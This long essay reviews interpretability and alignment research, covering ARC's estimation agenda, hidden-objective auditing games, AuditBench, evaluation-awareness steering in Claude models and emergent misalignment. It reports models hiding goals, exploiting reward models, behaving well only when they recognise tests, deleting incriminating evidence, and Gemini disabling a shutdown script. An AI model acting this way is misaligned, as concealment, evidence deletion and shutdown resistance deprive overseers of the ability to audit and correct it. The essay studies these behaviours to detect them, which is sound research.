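The organisers made the networks wider and shallower for Phase 2, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive. A one-person team then reached about tenth place with third-order cumulants, as 504aldo describes in *Everything we tried*. ARC still strongly expects the best possible method to be mechanistic. The contest can't refute that, because the matching sampling principle is only the claim that a good method exists, and contestants may not have found it.

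### From watching training to predicting catastrophe

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal account, describes how ARC hopes to use such methods. A program would monitor a model's training and record each new piece of structure as advice for a mechanistic estimator. The estimator would use this advice and a description of the inputs the model will receive to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure. Developers would then train the model to lower that probability, even if they had never seen a catastrophic output.

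ARC wants to watch training because the finished weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. Studying a network scrambled this way after training would be hopeless, but an observer could still have recorded each part as training added it. Naomi Saphra also wants to explain networks by their training, but mainly to learn why a part is there, whereas ARC needs the history to make its estimates hard to manipulate.

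The same account acknowledges that much of this plan is still missing. ARC doesn't know how to encode the structure that training creates. Low-order cumulants are enough for a random network, but in a trained one a few specific high-order cumulants can matter a great deal, and the advice would have to identify them. One idea is to describe the trained weights as a typical draw from some more structured distribution. ARC's researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example, and the account says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

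ARC's researchers have also spent very little time on how to combine real data with deductions about the model. Nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people will ask it for help with homework. ARC is willing to learn such facts from samples because nothing has shaped the world to deceive the model's developers, whereas training has shaped the model to look good to them.

ARC also hopes for mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag cases where a model gets a good score for an unusual reason. For example, a room might look safe on camera because someone has tampered with the camera. No one has managed to state this hope as a precise conjecture, and ARC has mostly put it aside. ARC also hasn't settled what goals to train the model to have, which the account calls the most neglected part of the programme.

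David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left very sceptical of the plan. ARC supported Matolcsi in writing up the objections, and Hilton (2025) recommended them to readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. Matolcsi (2025) argued in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that some of what a model learns has no deeper explanation. For example, a model simply has to learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack". But if an explanation may include such facts as assumptions, it might also include the assumption that the model always behaves well, which could conceal deception.

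Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC no longer allows such exceptions for anything a model computes. Even the value of a queen in chess must follow from the rules and the players' strategies. An explanation may assume only facts about the data, preferably simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. This makes the plan clearer and easier to refute, but also more ambitious. Jacob Hilton, who had at first hoped to postpone the problem, agreed with Matolcsi that any realistic use in alignment would have to deal with facts learned from data.

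### How much the small networks tell us

AlgZoo can make full understanding seem hopelessly far off. A model with a billion weights is more than two million times as large as the one ARC failed to fully understand. ARC thinks networks with a few hundred weights will probably have to become easy to understand before anyone can fully understand a language model. Some other ambitious researchers try to make the task easier by training networks with sparse circuits.

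However, the number of weights is a poor measure of difficulty, as the modular addition network with over 200,000 weights showed. ARC's standard is also very strict, because an explanation has to account for a network's mistakes as well as its successes. The leave-one-out maxima would be a satisfying discovery for most scientific purposes, but the strictness is reasonable for alignment because developers need to predict the mistakes.

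The better argument for ARC is that its definition makes progress measurable. Researchers improved sparse autoencoders for more than a year before comparing them properly with simple probes, while ARC's definition includes a comparison with a strong competing method from the start. That comparison has already helped. ARC introduced cumulant propagation in 2022, but its researchers say they found the corrections that make it accurate only after they set out to beat sampling. When Wu and colleagues removed two of those corrections, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

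But even with a good measure, beating sampling on random networks could be a real advance that doesn't bring the goal much closer, like improving the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders. The next informative result would be on a trained network. In late 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on networks with two layers of weights, of which only the second is trained, but it hadn't solved even that case. So far, I think ARC's definition has been more useful for showing which methods fail than for explaining any trained network beyond the very smallest.

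### Christiano's return

Christiano, who previously led alignment at OpenAI and AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. Hilton stayed as vice-president of research. According to the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), published in November, Christiano has also recently joined OpenAI's board.

Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, gives a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will stop working before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and describes the programme as a backup for that case. The programme depends on two bets. The first, which Christiano considers very likely to be right, is that everything a computer does has a good explanation. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, so gradient descent can find an explanation for any network it can train. Christiano gives this less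 than even odds.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and estimates that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. ARC plans to grow rapidly and, under a new project lead, to automate as much of its research as it can. Christiano also thinks that if the programme is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

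## Hidden goals, evaluation awareness and emergent misalignment

Christiano describes ARC's programme as a backup in case existing alignment methods stop working. Those methods already face problems that studying a model's behaviour may not resolve. A model might have a hidden goal, or behave well only because it recognises a test, and a small amount of bad training data can make it misbehave in many situations. Researchers have looked inside models to study all three problems, though they could often also have used methods that take less work, such as reading what the model writes.

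### A model trained to please its grader

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published a paper on an auditing game. One team trained a model to have a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to find it.

The objective involved reward models, networks that score a chatbot's answers roughly as people would. Developers train chatbots to get high scores, so a chatbot can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. Marks and colleagues trained their model on invented documents describing 52 such mistakes, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit the mistakes and hide that it was doing so.

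Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated this with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. In one answer, the model wrote that July has "31.0 days", because, according to the documents, reward models score decimals higher. It also exploited five mistakes the researchers had left out of the later training, which suggests it had learned a general aim and not just a list of tricks.

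Three of the four teams in the original game discovered the objective. They had the model's weights and training data, and they used SAEs, prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective, and searches of the data. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model, failed.

The fourth team lacked both the training data and access to the internals, so the comparison doesn't show that access to the internals made the difference. Google DeepMind's interpretability team points out that a small fraction of the training data consisted of obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. Developers have their own training data, but it probably wouldn't include documents describing a goal that arose by accident.

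People can't play the same game twice, so Anthropic built an AI agent to play it repeatedly. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), the agent found the objective in 13% of runs. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Part of that gain comes from making more attempts, since four independent runs would include at least one success about 43% of the time. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both key to winning. In one run, the agent used an interpretability tool to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model.

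The replication is less encouraging about SAEs. One feature was active whenever the model exploited one of the mistakes, whether by adding a decimal point or recommending a film. But in the original Llama model, the same feature responded mostly to chemistry and other technical text. An auditor who saw only the feature's usual label might have ignored it, and the researchers didn't know whether it would have helped.

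### Fifty-six models with something to hide

A single game can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They gave an AI agent ordinary chat access and usually one extra tool, then counted how often the true behaviour was among the agent's ten guesses.

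| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer whose opening words are fixed | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. In each, a second language model writes many different prompts and collects the answers. Without the second model, the three techniques did no better than chat alone. Sparse autoencoders added little for any type of model, and steering towards honesty did harm because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

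SAEs did help in one case. With chat alone, the agent exposed a model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE added, it succeeded in 8, because features related to regulation prompted it to ask about the topic. But two of the prompting tools succeeded in 15 runs. In another case, the SAE found features for competitive programming problems in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent still needed to think of the right hypothesis. It asked generic questions about puzzles instead and missed the cheating.

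The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations, and further training had penalised them for confessing. For these models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A model that hides a goal competently may be more like them than like the easy ones, so this is a poor result for every method, including those that don't use interpretability. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that narrow training can leave unusually readable traces, so a goal that developed more gradually might be even harder to find.

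Audits work better on models that don't hide anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and didn't flag either of two harmless ones.

### No misbehaviour in a hundred tests

Developers often test alignment by staging scenarios that give a model a reason and an opportunity to misbehave. In one scenario, a model reads emails revealing that a compliance scan will expose its misconduct, and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of 100 such scenarios, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, misbehaved in none of them.

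However, Sonnet 4.5 also wrote in more than 80% of its answers that the situation looked like a test. This is called evaluation awareness. A developer could read the answers, discard the ones that mention a test and score the rest, but that doesn't work if the model sometimes recognises a test without mentioning it.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers investigated this possibility by training an SAE and comparing the model's activations early and late in post-training. Several features for fake or fictional content had become much more active on the staged scenarios. The researchers already knew from the model's answers that it was mentioning tests more often as training went on, so the SAE wasn't their only evidence.

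To find out whether this awareness affected behaviour, they used contrast pairs. One pair consisted of the sentences "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They recorded the activations at the end of each and subtracted:

$$v = a_{\text{fictional}} - a_{\text{real}}$$

They then subtracted a multiple of this steering vector at every token while the model worked through a test:

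$$a' = a - c\,v$$

where $c$ sets the strength. If the vector represents the difference between fiction and reality, the model should now treat the scenario as more real.

The researchers tried four contrast vectors and ten SAE features. Suppressing any of them made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, usually in 1–5% of scenarios and at most in 8–9%.

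Google DeepMind describes this as misalignment rising from 0% to roughly 8%. The 8% is the highest result among 14 directions, at strengths the researchers had adjusted to produce visible effects, so it is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use. The increase does show that the 0% score depended partly on the model recognising the tests.

### Checking that the vector did only what it should

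A steering vector may change more than its makers intended. Suppose one direction in the activations represents "this is fictional" and another represents "be careful". If the fictional sentence raises the first by 2 and the second by 0.5, subtracting the contrast vector makes the model less careful as well as less suspicious. The model might then misbehave because it is less careful, which has nothing to do with tests.

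As its main check, Anthropic suppressed ten random SAE features with the same strength as the chosen ones. This never caused misbehaviour, so a strong push in an arbitrary direction isn't enough to cause it. The check doesn't rule out a vector that mixes awareness with caution. Anthropic acknowledged this possibility but thought it less likely, because the contrast sentences don't mention good or bad behaviour.

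The results on other tests provide some further evidence:

| Test | Answers that mentioned a test | Misbehaviour before steering | Misbehaviour after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 staged temptations | Over 80% | 0 | Up to 8–9% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0 | A few percent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

If the vectors simply removed caution, one might expect misbehaviour in the financial scenarios too, where the model seldom mentioned a test. The lack of effect there fits Anthropic's explanation better, although those scenarios may just be less tempting. Another possibility is that steering degraded the model's reasoning. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual for a misbehaving model.

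*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures how steering each of 67 behaviours changes the others. Doing the same for evaluation awareness would be a more thorough check, because it would show whether a vector also affects honesty or obedience.

DeepMind's team stresses that SAE features did no better than a contrast pair, despite years of work on SAEs. One likely reason is that the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. Two contrasting sentences can define a direction for that concept, while an SAE isn't aimed at any particular concept. One of the ten SAE features responded to lessons or tests from fate or God, which are related to evaluation but not the same.

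Anthropic also didn't compare the two kinds of vector at equal strength. It gave all the SAE vectors the same length but let the lengths of the contrast vectors vary. In longer audits, in which another model played the user, the two most notable interventions were suppressing the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content and using the fiction-and-reality vector. The evidence better supports the claim that SAEs weren't necessary for this intervention than the claim that they were worse at it.

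An even simpler method is to tell the model that it isn't being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model that produces a particular marker more often when the prompt suggests an evaluation. Adding a sentence that said the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, and steering vectors were less effective. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) made a broader comparison of steering methods on two models and found that none beat ordinary prompting after accounting for side effects.

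These results make prompting a necessary comparison for steering, but prompting may not remain a good substitute. A capable model could treat an assurance that it isn't being tested as evidence that it is, whereas steering doesn't depend on the model accepting any such assurance.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and gave it a separate section in that model's system card. The main result, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, was that suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions and had little effect on other tests. Anthropic offered two interpretations. The model might be more likely to help with misuse in real life than in tests, or checking whether it is being tested might be part of how it recognises misuse in any setting. The second would be much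 less worrying, because the model would also run that check on a real criminal's request.

Steering Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) again increased cooperation with misuse and had limited effects on deception and power-seeking, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the model's system card. Analysis of the model's internals indicated evaluation awareness in about 29% of audit scenarios. Anthropic used internal analysis during training as well as in a final check, monitoring the model's activations on a large scale during reinforcement learning.

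In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Its activations also largely distinguished tests from real use, though this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Anthropic also examined the internals of Claude Mythos 5 when it took reckless or destructive actions for a user, and the analysis indicated that the model knew it was doing something wrong. This is useful because a model that knowingly breaks a rule needs a different remedy from one that has misunderstood it.

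These analyses mostly identify what a model represents and test whether changing it affects behaviour. They seldom explain how the representation leads to the behaviour, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it didn't understand the mechanism behind its result on Sonnet 4.5. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic still underestimates evaluation awareness, partly because monitors that read a model's reasoning miss whatever the model doesn't write down.

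### When reading the reasoning was enough

Google DeepMind's team had a case that didn't require examining the model's internals. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems in a computer terminal and told it that it would be shut down when it asked for a certain problem. The terminal also contained the shutdown script, which the model sometimes disabled, occasionally even when the instructions said "please let us shut you down".

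The model sometimes put finishing its problems ahead of allowing a shutdown, which looks like an attempt to preserve itself. Google DeepMind's researchers read its written reasoning first, because studying the internals of such a large model would have been expensive. The model seemed confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers made clear that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

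Like an intervention on activations, the experiment tests a causal explanation, but it needs only one extra sentence. The result isn't conclusive about the model's motives. A model that wanted to keep running might also obey an unmistakable order, since disobeying would be more obvious. But the result can be explained without that motive, and the simple explanation had correctly predicted what would remove the behaviour.

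The finding doesn't hold for every model. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. DeepMind's team guesses that these models treat the script as a coding puzzle, but it couldn't check because the models are closed.

Reading a model's reasoning works when the relevant step is in the text. That step was missing when Claude 3.5 Haiku invented a cosine calculation, and it is also missing when a model recognizes a test without saying so. It therefore makes sense to read the reasoning first and examine the model's internals when the text leaves a specific question open, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5.

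### From insecure code to general malice

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported training GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws the user hadn't asked for. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, and some said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. They had found it by accident, and experts surveyed before publication didn't expect it.

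In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but the general misalignment disappeared. The model seemed to be learning what kind of assistant would give such answers, not just how to write bad code.

Work on internals followed within four months. In June, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used SAEs to compare models before and after such training, and found features for misaligned "personas". A feature for a toxic persona had the largest effect, and steering with it could increase or reduce the misbehaviour. The same month, Anna Soligo and colleagues reported that models trained on different harmful datasets developed similar misalignment directions.

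Researchers found remedies just as fast. OpenAI's team found that retraining a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples largely restored its behaviour. In July Runjin Chen and colleagues, including Jack Lindsey, found a vector for an evil persona by contrasting activations under evil and kind instructions. Adding this vector during training reduced the pressure on the weights to move in that direction. Helena Casademunt, Caden Juang and colleagues removed unwanted concepts from the activations during training, which prevented much of the misalignment without changing the data.

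Researchers could have discovered the problem and one of its remedies without knowing anything about internals. Betley and colleagues found the problem by asking the model questions, and the remedy, retraining on good examples, is an ordinary technique. OpenAI's researchers also found references to a "bad boy persona" in what a reasoning model wrote. Studying internals added a way to detect the change and to prevent it when the data couldn't be fixed.

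In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that emergent misalignment could also arise in realistic training. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning became misaligned more broadly. One effective remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still learned to cheat, but it didn't become generally misaligned. This remedy is similar to Betley and colleagues' security-class experiment, so an observation about behaviour had pointed towards a simple and practical fix.

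### Predicting how far the damage spreads

None of these results explains why narrow training should have such broad effects. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried to predict at least where the effects would appear. Before any harmful training, they recorded a model's activation $x$ for each of 822 test prompts and the average activation $\mu$ for the harmful training prompts. They measured the distance between them as

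$$d = 1 - \frac{x \cdot \mu}{\lVert x \rVert\,\lVert \mu \rVert}$$

which is 0 if the two point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. After training, the model gave the most harmful answers to prompts that had been closest to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation was −0.73. It was only −0.07 for the models before harmful training, so those prompts weren't simply more likely to provoke harmful answers in any model.

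This is a real prediction and takes little compute, but the figure of −0.73 overstates its precision. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which hides much of the variation between individual prompts, and reported the layer that gave the best result. Distance also failed to predict what happened when they added random tokens to a prompt or rephrased it.

They also tested whether different datasets produce one common misalignment direction. Directions from models trained on bad medical and financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 is identical), but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing a medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from it increased them to 15.3%. A developer who assumed that the earlier finding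 always held could have made the model more misaligned.

Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation too, but their evidence for this is weaker. When they told ordinary models to act evil, the harmfulness of the answers generally didn't depend on distance, but in one of the four models it did, about as strongly as after harmful training. A persona learned from examples might also be active mainly in situations resembling those examples, which would fit both the persona features and the effect of distance.

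The most promising explanation, which Soligo and colleagues argued for in 2026, is that becoming generally misaligned is an easier way to fit the harmful data than becoming misaligned on one subject only. They needed an extra penalty during training to reach the narrow solution, and the general one fitted the data better and was more stable. Consistent with this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several training schedules and found no run that fitted the data equally well while staying better aligned.

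If Soligo and colleagues are right, emergent misalignment resembles the modular addition networks, in which training favoured one of several possible solutions. Theorists derived the preference in modular addition from the structure of the task, but nobody has derived the preference for general misalignment, which presumably depends on how a model represents good and bad behaviour after training on much of the internet. Twenty-one months after the first observation, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still described the cause as contested. Researchers have tested their explanations on different models and training methods, so the explanations can't yet be compared directly.

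### What the cases predicted about later models

After steering Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic expected other Claude models to be sensitive to evaluation awareness too, and Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were. All three models became more willing to go along with harmful requests but showed little sign of pursuing harmful goals of their own. This regularity is useful, but it comes from one company's models and related methods. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing evaluation awareness didn't increase a bias towards self-preservation in two models from outside that series.

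The size of the effect didn't carry over in the same way. It varied between tests of Sonnet 4.5, and an earlier version of that model was more sensitive than the final one, so Anthropic had to repeat the measurement for each model. Repeating it is easy because a contrast pair is only two sentences.

Findings about auditing tools transferred less reliably. Two prompting techniques revealed something about the hidden objective in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts in the original game, but almost never in the replication. In *AuditBench*, how useful a tool was depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. An auditor of a real model with an accidental goal wouldn't have that information.

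Distance from the training data is the closest to a general rule in these cases. Li and colleagues applied the same measure to six models from three families. It requires only the original model and the proposed data, so a developer could use it to choose which subjects to test after training a new model. It would be less helpful for a goal that developed during reinforcement learning, because they studied only training on fixed examples.

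## Deadlines and the automation of research

How much these methods can help with alignment depends on when they are ready. In the meantime, developers keep training more capable models. Researchers who broadly agree about the results so far still disagree about how many years they have and how to use that time.

### A race with two finishing dates

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay about a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He would "bet strongly" that within 5–10 years researchers will be able to reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, much as doctors do with an MRI scanner. But he warns that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On these dates, reliable diagnosis would come at least three years after such systems.

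To narrow the gap, Amodei wants more researchers to work on interpretability. He also argues that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use part of it to understand their models. By his own figures, even a two-year delay wouldn't close the gap. His better point is that partial progress still helps, because each advance makes some problems easier to diagnose. Anthropic also set a nearer goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. That looks hard to reach with a year or less left, since no tool in *AuditBench* helped much with the models that hid their behaviour best.

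Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It gives particular weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, arrives in two to five years. The team considers those cases the most important to influence, and today's models are also better stand-ins for systems that arrive soon. It would still recommend much the same approach if AGI were twenty years away, because it thinks research with frequent feedback makes faster progress for the same effort.

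### Measuring progress along the way

The team gets its feedback from proxy tasks, such as the auditing game with a hidden objective. Researchers should try the simplest methods first. They may also explore without a task, but the team tries to get a good signal within two weeks. If they then can't find a task that their insight helps with, they should extend the time at most once, or move on.

A proxy task can also mislead. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score very well and still miss any model that lies competently. The team therefore wants researchers to keep asking how their task differs from the real goal. It is also wary of open exploration in toy models and very small language models, whose quirks may not appear in larger ones. That warning would apply to most of the work on modular addition.

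Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious approach a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Gao expects AGI to look very different from current models, so methods that merely happen to work now will eventually fail. Researchers who know why a method works are more likely to foresee the failure. Gao compares the alternative to fixing software by switching settings on and off until the problem goes away.

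Gao also disputes that ambitious research lacks feedback, and proposes two kinds of measurement. The first tests features by replacing their activations with those that a written explanation predicts, then checking how much worse the model performs. Tigges and colleagues later did something similar with neurons. The second disables the rest of the network to test a circuit's faithfulness, meaning whether the circuit is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour.

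Gao's main example of progress involves completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022 researchers traced this behaviour in a small language model to more than two dozen attention heads. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit contained over 1,500. The researchers hadn't tried to explain the MLPs. Gao's team instead trains new models with very few connections between their parts. In these models, about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of roughly similar complexity, and a person can often understand the circuit fully in a day.

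The newer test of faithfulness is also slightly stricter. In both tests, researchers replace the activity of every part outside the circuit with its average. If they average only over sentences about Mary and John, the replacement still carries some information about the task, such as that a name comes next. Gao's team averages over all kinds of training text, which removes most of that information.

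The comparison favours the new method partly because the team built its models to be easy to read. Nobody has shown that the technique can explain an existing commercial model, though Gao guesses that researchers could extend it. Randomly chosen neurons in the sparse models are also much less clear than those in the published circuits. Gao doesn't expect sparse training to scale to the largest models. The hope is that researchers would learn from a fully readable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, how to make a readable GPT-2.

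These measurements give ambitious researchers a way to notice failure, which many SAE researchers lacked while they improved reconstruction scores. But Gao says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measurements anyone has devised, and researchers can't tell from a zero whether a technique is close to working or hopeless. DeepMind's team would judge ambitious work by what it achieves on practical tasks, where a simple probe might still do better.

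### Exploring without a target

Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 to make it less aware of tests, thinks objective tasks help researchers check a finding but don't help them much in reaching one. According to Google DeepMind, that experiment began when somebody wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. Another project that Lindsey supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and went on for a month or two without a clear goal. The researchers then noticed that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to represent how much the model was behaving like an assistant. They could only then set a task, such as using the direction to make a model harder to manipulate. A two-week limit might have ended the project before they found anything.

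DeepMind's team accepts this but thinks Lindsey's circumstances are unusual. Lindsey's colleagues are often the first to study a new model's internals, so they have a good chance of finding something interesting wherever they look. A student examining a model that hundreds of people have already studied is less likely to.

*In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), by David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, uses an example from astronomy. By 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were selling spectacles. In 1609 Galileo ground lenses from Murano glass, increased the telescope's magnification from three times to twenty times, and showed the Venetian Senate ships that were still too far away to see with the naked eye. The senators doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, although doing so had no practical use, and discovered the moons of Jupiter.

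A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he hoped to learn something about whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Bau agreed and changed the text. In the corrected version, Galileo, like Darwin and Faraday, explored with a question in mind. He also depended on a practical industry for his lenses, so his example supports pragmatic work about as well as it supports curiosity.

Another critic, replying to DeepMind's team, asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. Neither could have predicted how his theory would change the world. This is a good argument against requiring every scientist to justify a project by its consequences, but it is weaker as advice to someone with a deadline, because a theory that takes as long as Darwin's would come too late. DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should do basic science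 and claims only that too many do now, because they enjoy it.

### Who has to understand the explanation

A commenter on Gao's essay argued that full understanding is unattainable because models absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold in mind. Considering only the detail needed for one question doesn't solve the problem, in the commenter's view, because the answer could still be wrong if an unexamined part of the model overrides it. Gao's supporters could settle for explanations that are probably right, but the commenter saw little difference between that and pragmatic interpretability.

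The objection is convincing if a person has to do the understanding. ARC avoids it by writing explanations for an algorithm to read. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-founded the research lab Transluce, suggests a compromise in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (December 2025). Researchers would train an AI assistant to understand models and answer people's questions about them, using a task that requires knowledge of a model's internals, such as predicting the effects of interventions. More data and computing power should then improve the assistant without a person having to study every circuit.

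In Transluce's example, the Predictive Concept Decoder, an encoder reduces a model's activations to a short list of concepts, and a decoder answers questions about the model's behaviour using only that list. People can also inspect the list, so they have some way to check where an answer came from.

This combines a measurable task with a more complete understanding than people could manage, but that understanding is in another neural network. The encoder and decoder train together, so they could learn to use a concept in a way its label doesn't suggest, which would mislead a person reading the list. Steinhardt proposes rewarding assistants for explanations that help people make correct predictions, which should discourage this. The essay gives no figures for how often the assistant's answers are right.

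### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple model makes it easier to see what these disagreements depend on. The value of an approach is

$$V = d \times c \times u$$

where $d$ is the chance that it delivers something usable before the deadline, $c$ is the chance that the result carries over to later models, and $u$ is how useful it is if it does. Suppose the deadline is six years away. The numbers below are invented, and only their ratios matter.

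| Approach | $d$ | $c$ | $u$ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case studies of current models | 0.8 | 0.4 | 10 | 3.2 |
| A theory that predicts rare failures | 0.05 | 0.8 | 50 | 2.0 |

The estimated value of case studies is 1.6 times that of theory. Because the terms are multiplied together, changing any one of them by that factor would close the gap. The two would be equal if theory's chance of success were 8% rather than 5%, and nobody can estimate such a small chance that precisely. Using Christiano's estimate of about 10% for ARC's most ambitious goals, theory would have a value of 4.0, which case studies couldn't exceed even if they were certain to succeed.

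The ranking also depends on whether findings or methods have to carry over to later models. DeepMind's team thinks most safety-relevant contributions from work on today's models will be methods, because facts about a current model are seldom useful for a very different one. Anthropic had to measure the effect of evaluation awareness again on each new Claude model, but could reuse the technique. If we count only particular findings and set $c$ for case studies at 0.2, the value of case studies falls to 1.6 and theory ranks above them. Their value rises to 5.6 if we count methods and set $c$ at 0.7.

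Usefulness should mean what an approach adds to simpler methods. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, notes that when GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to find a circuit. In the near term, Potts would rely on large teams of people and AIs trying to expose a model's weaknesses, and would invest in interpretability for when such tests start to fail. On that view, $u$ is small today and grows as models become harder to test.

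In the model, description and theory compete, but theorists of modular addition started from a description. If case studies raised theory's chance of success from 5% to 6%, that alone would add 0.4 to the value of the case studies.

### When AI speeds up its own development

The deadline also moves. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

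Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that the results may not apply to messier work, because much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

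METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of the year. Extending a recent trend is a crude way to forecast, but even the acceleration METR currently estimates would matter a great deal for interpretability.

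If capabilities advance twice as fast as before, a deadline that was six years away is now three years away. Interpretability researchers still get six years' worth of work done if AI doubles their speed too. At 1.2 times their old speed they get 3.6 years' worth done, and at four times, twelve. The next table applies this to the invented numbers, assuming that each year's worth of work has the same chance of success.

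| Speed of interpretability research | Years' worth of work | Value of case studies | Value of theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 times | 6 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 4 times | 12 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

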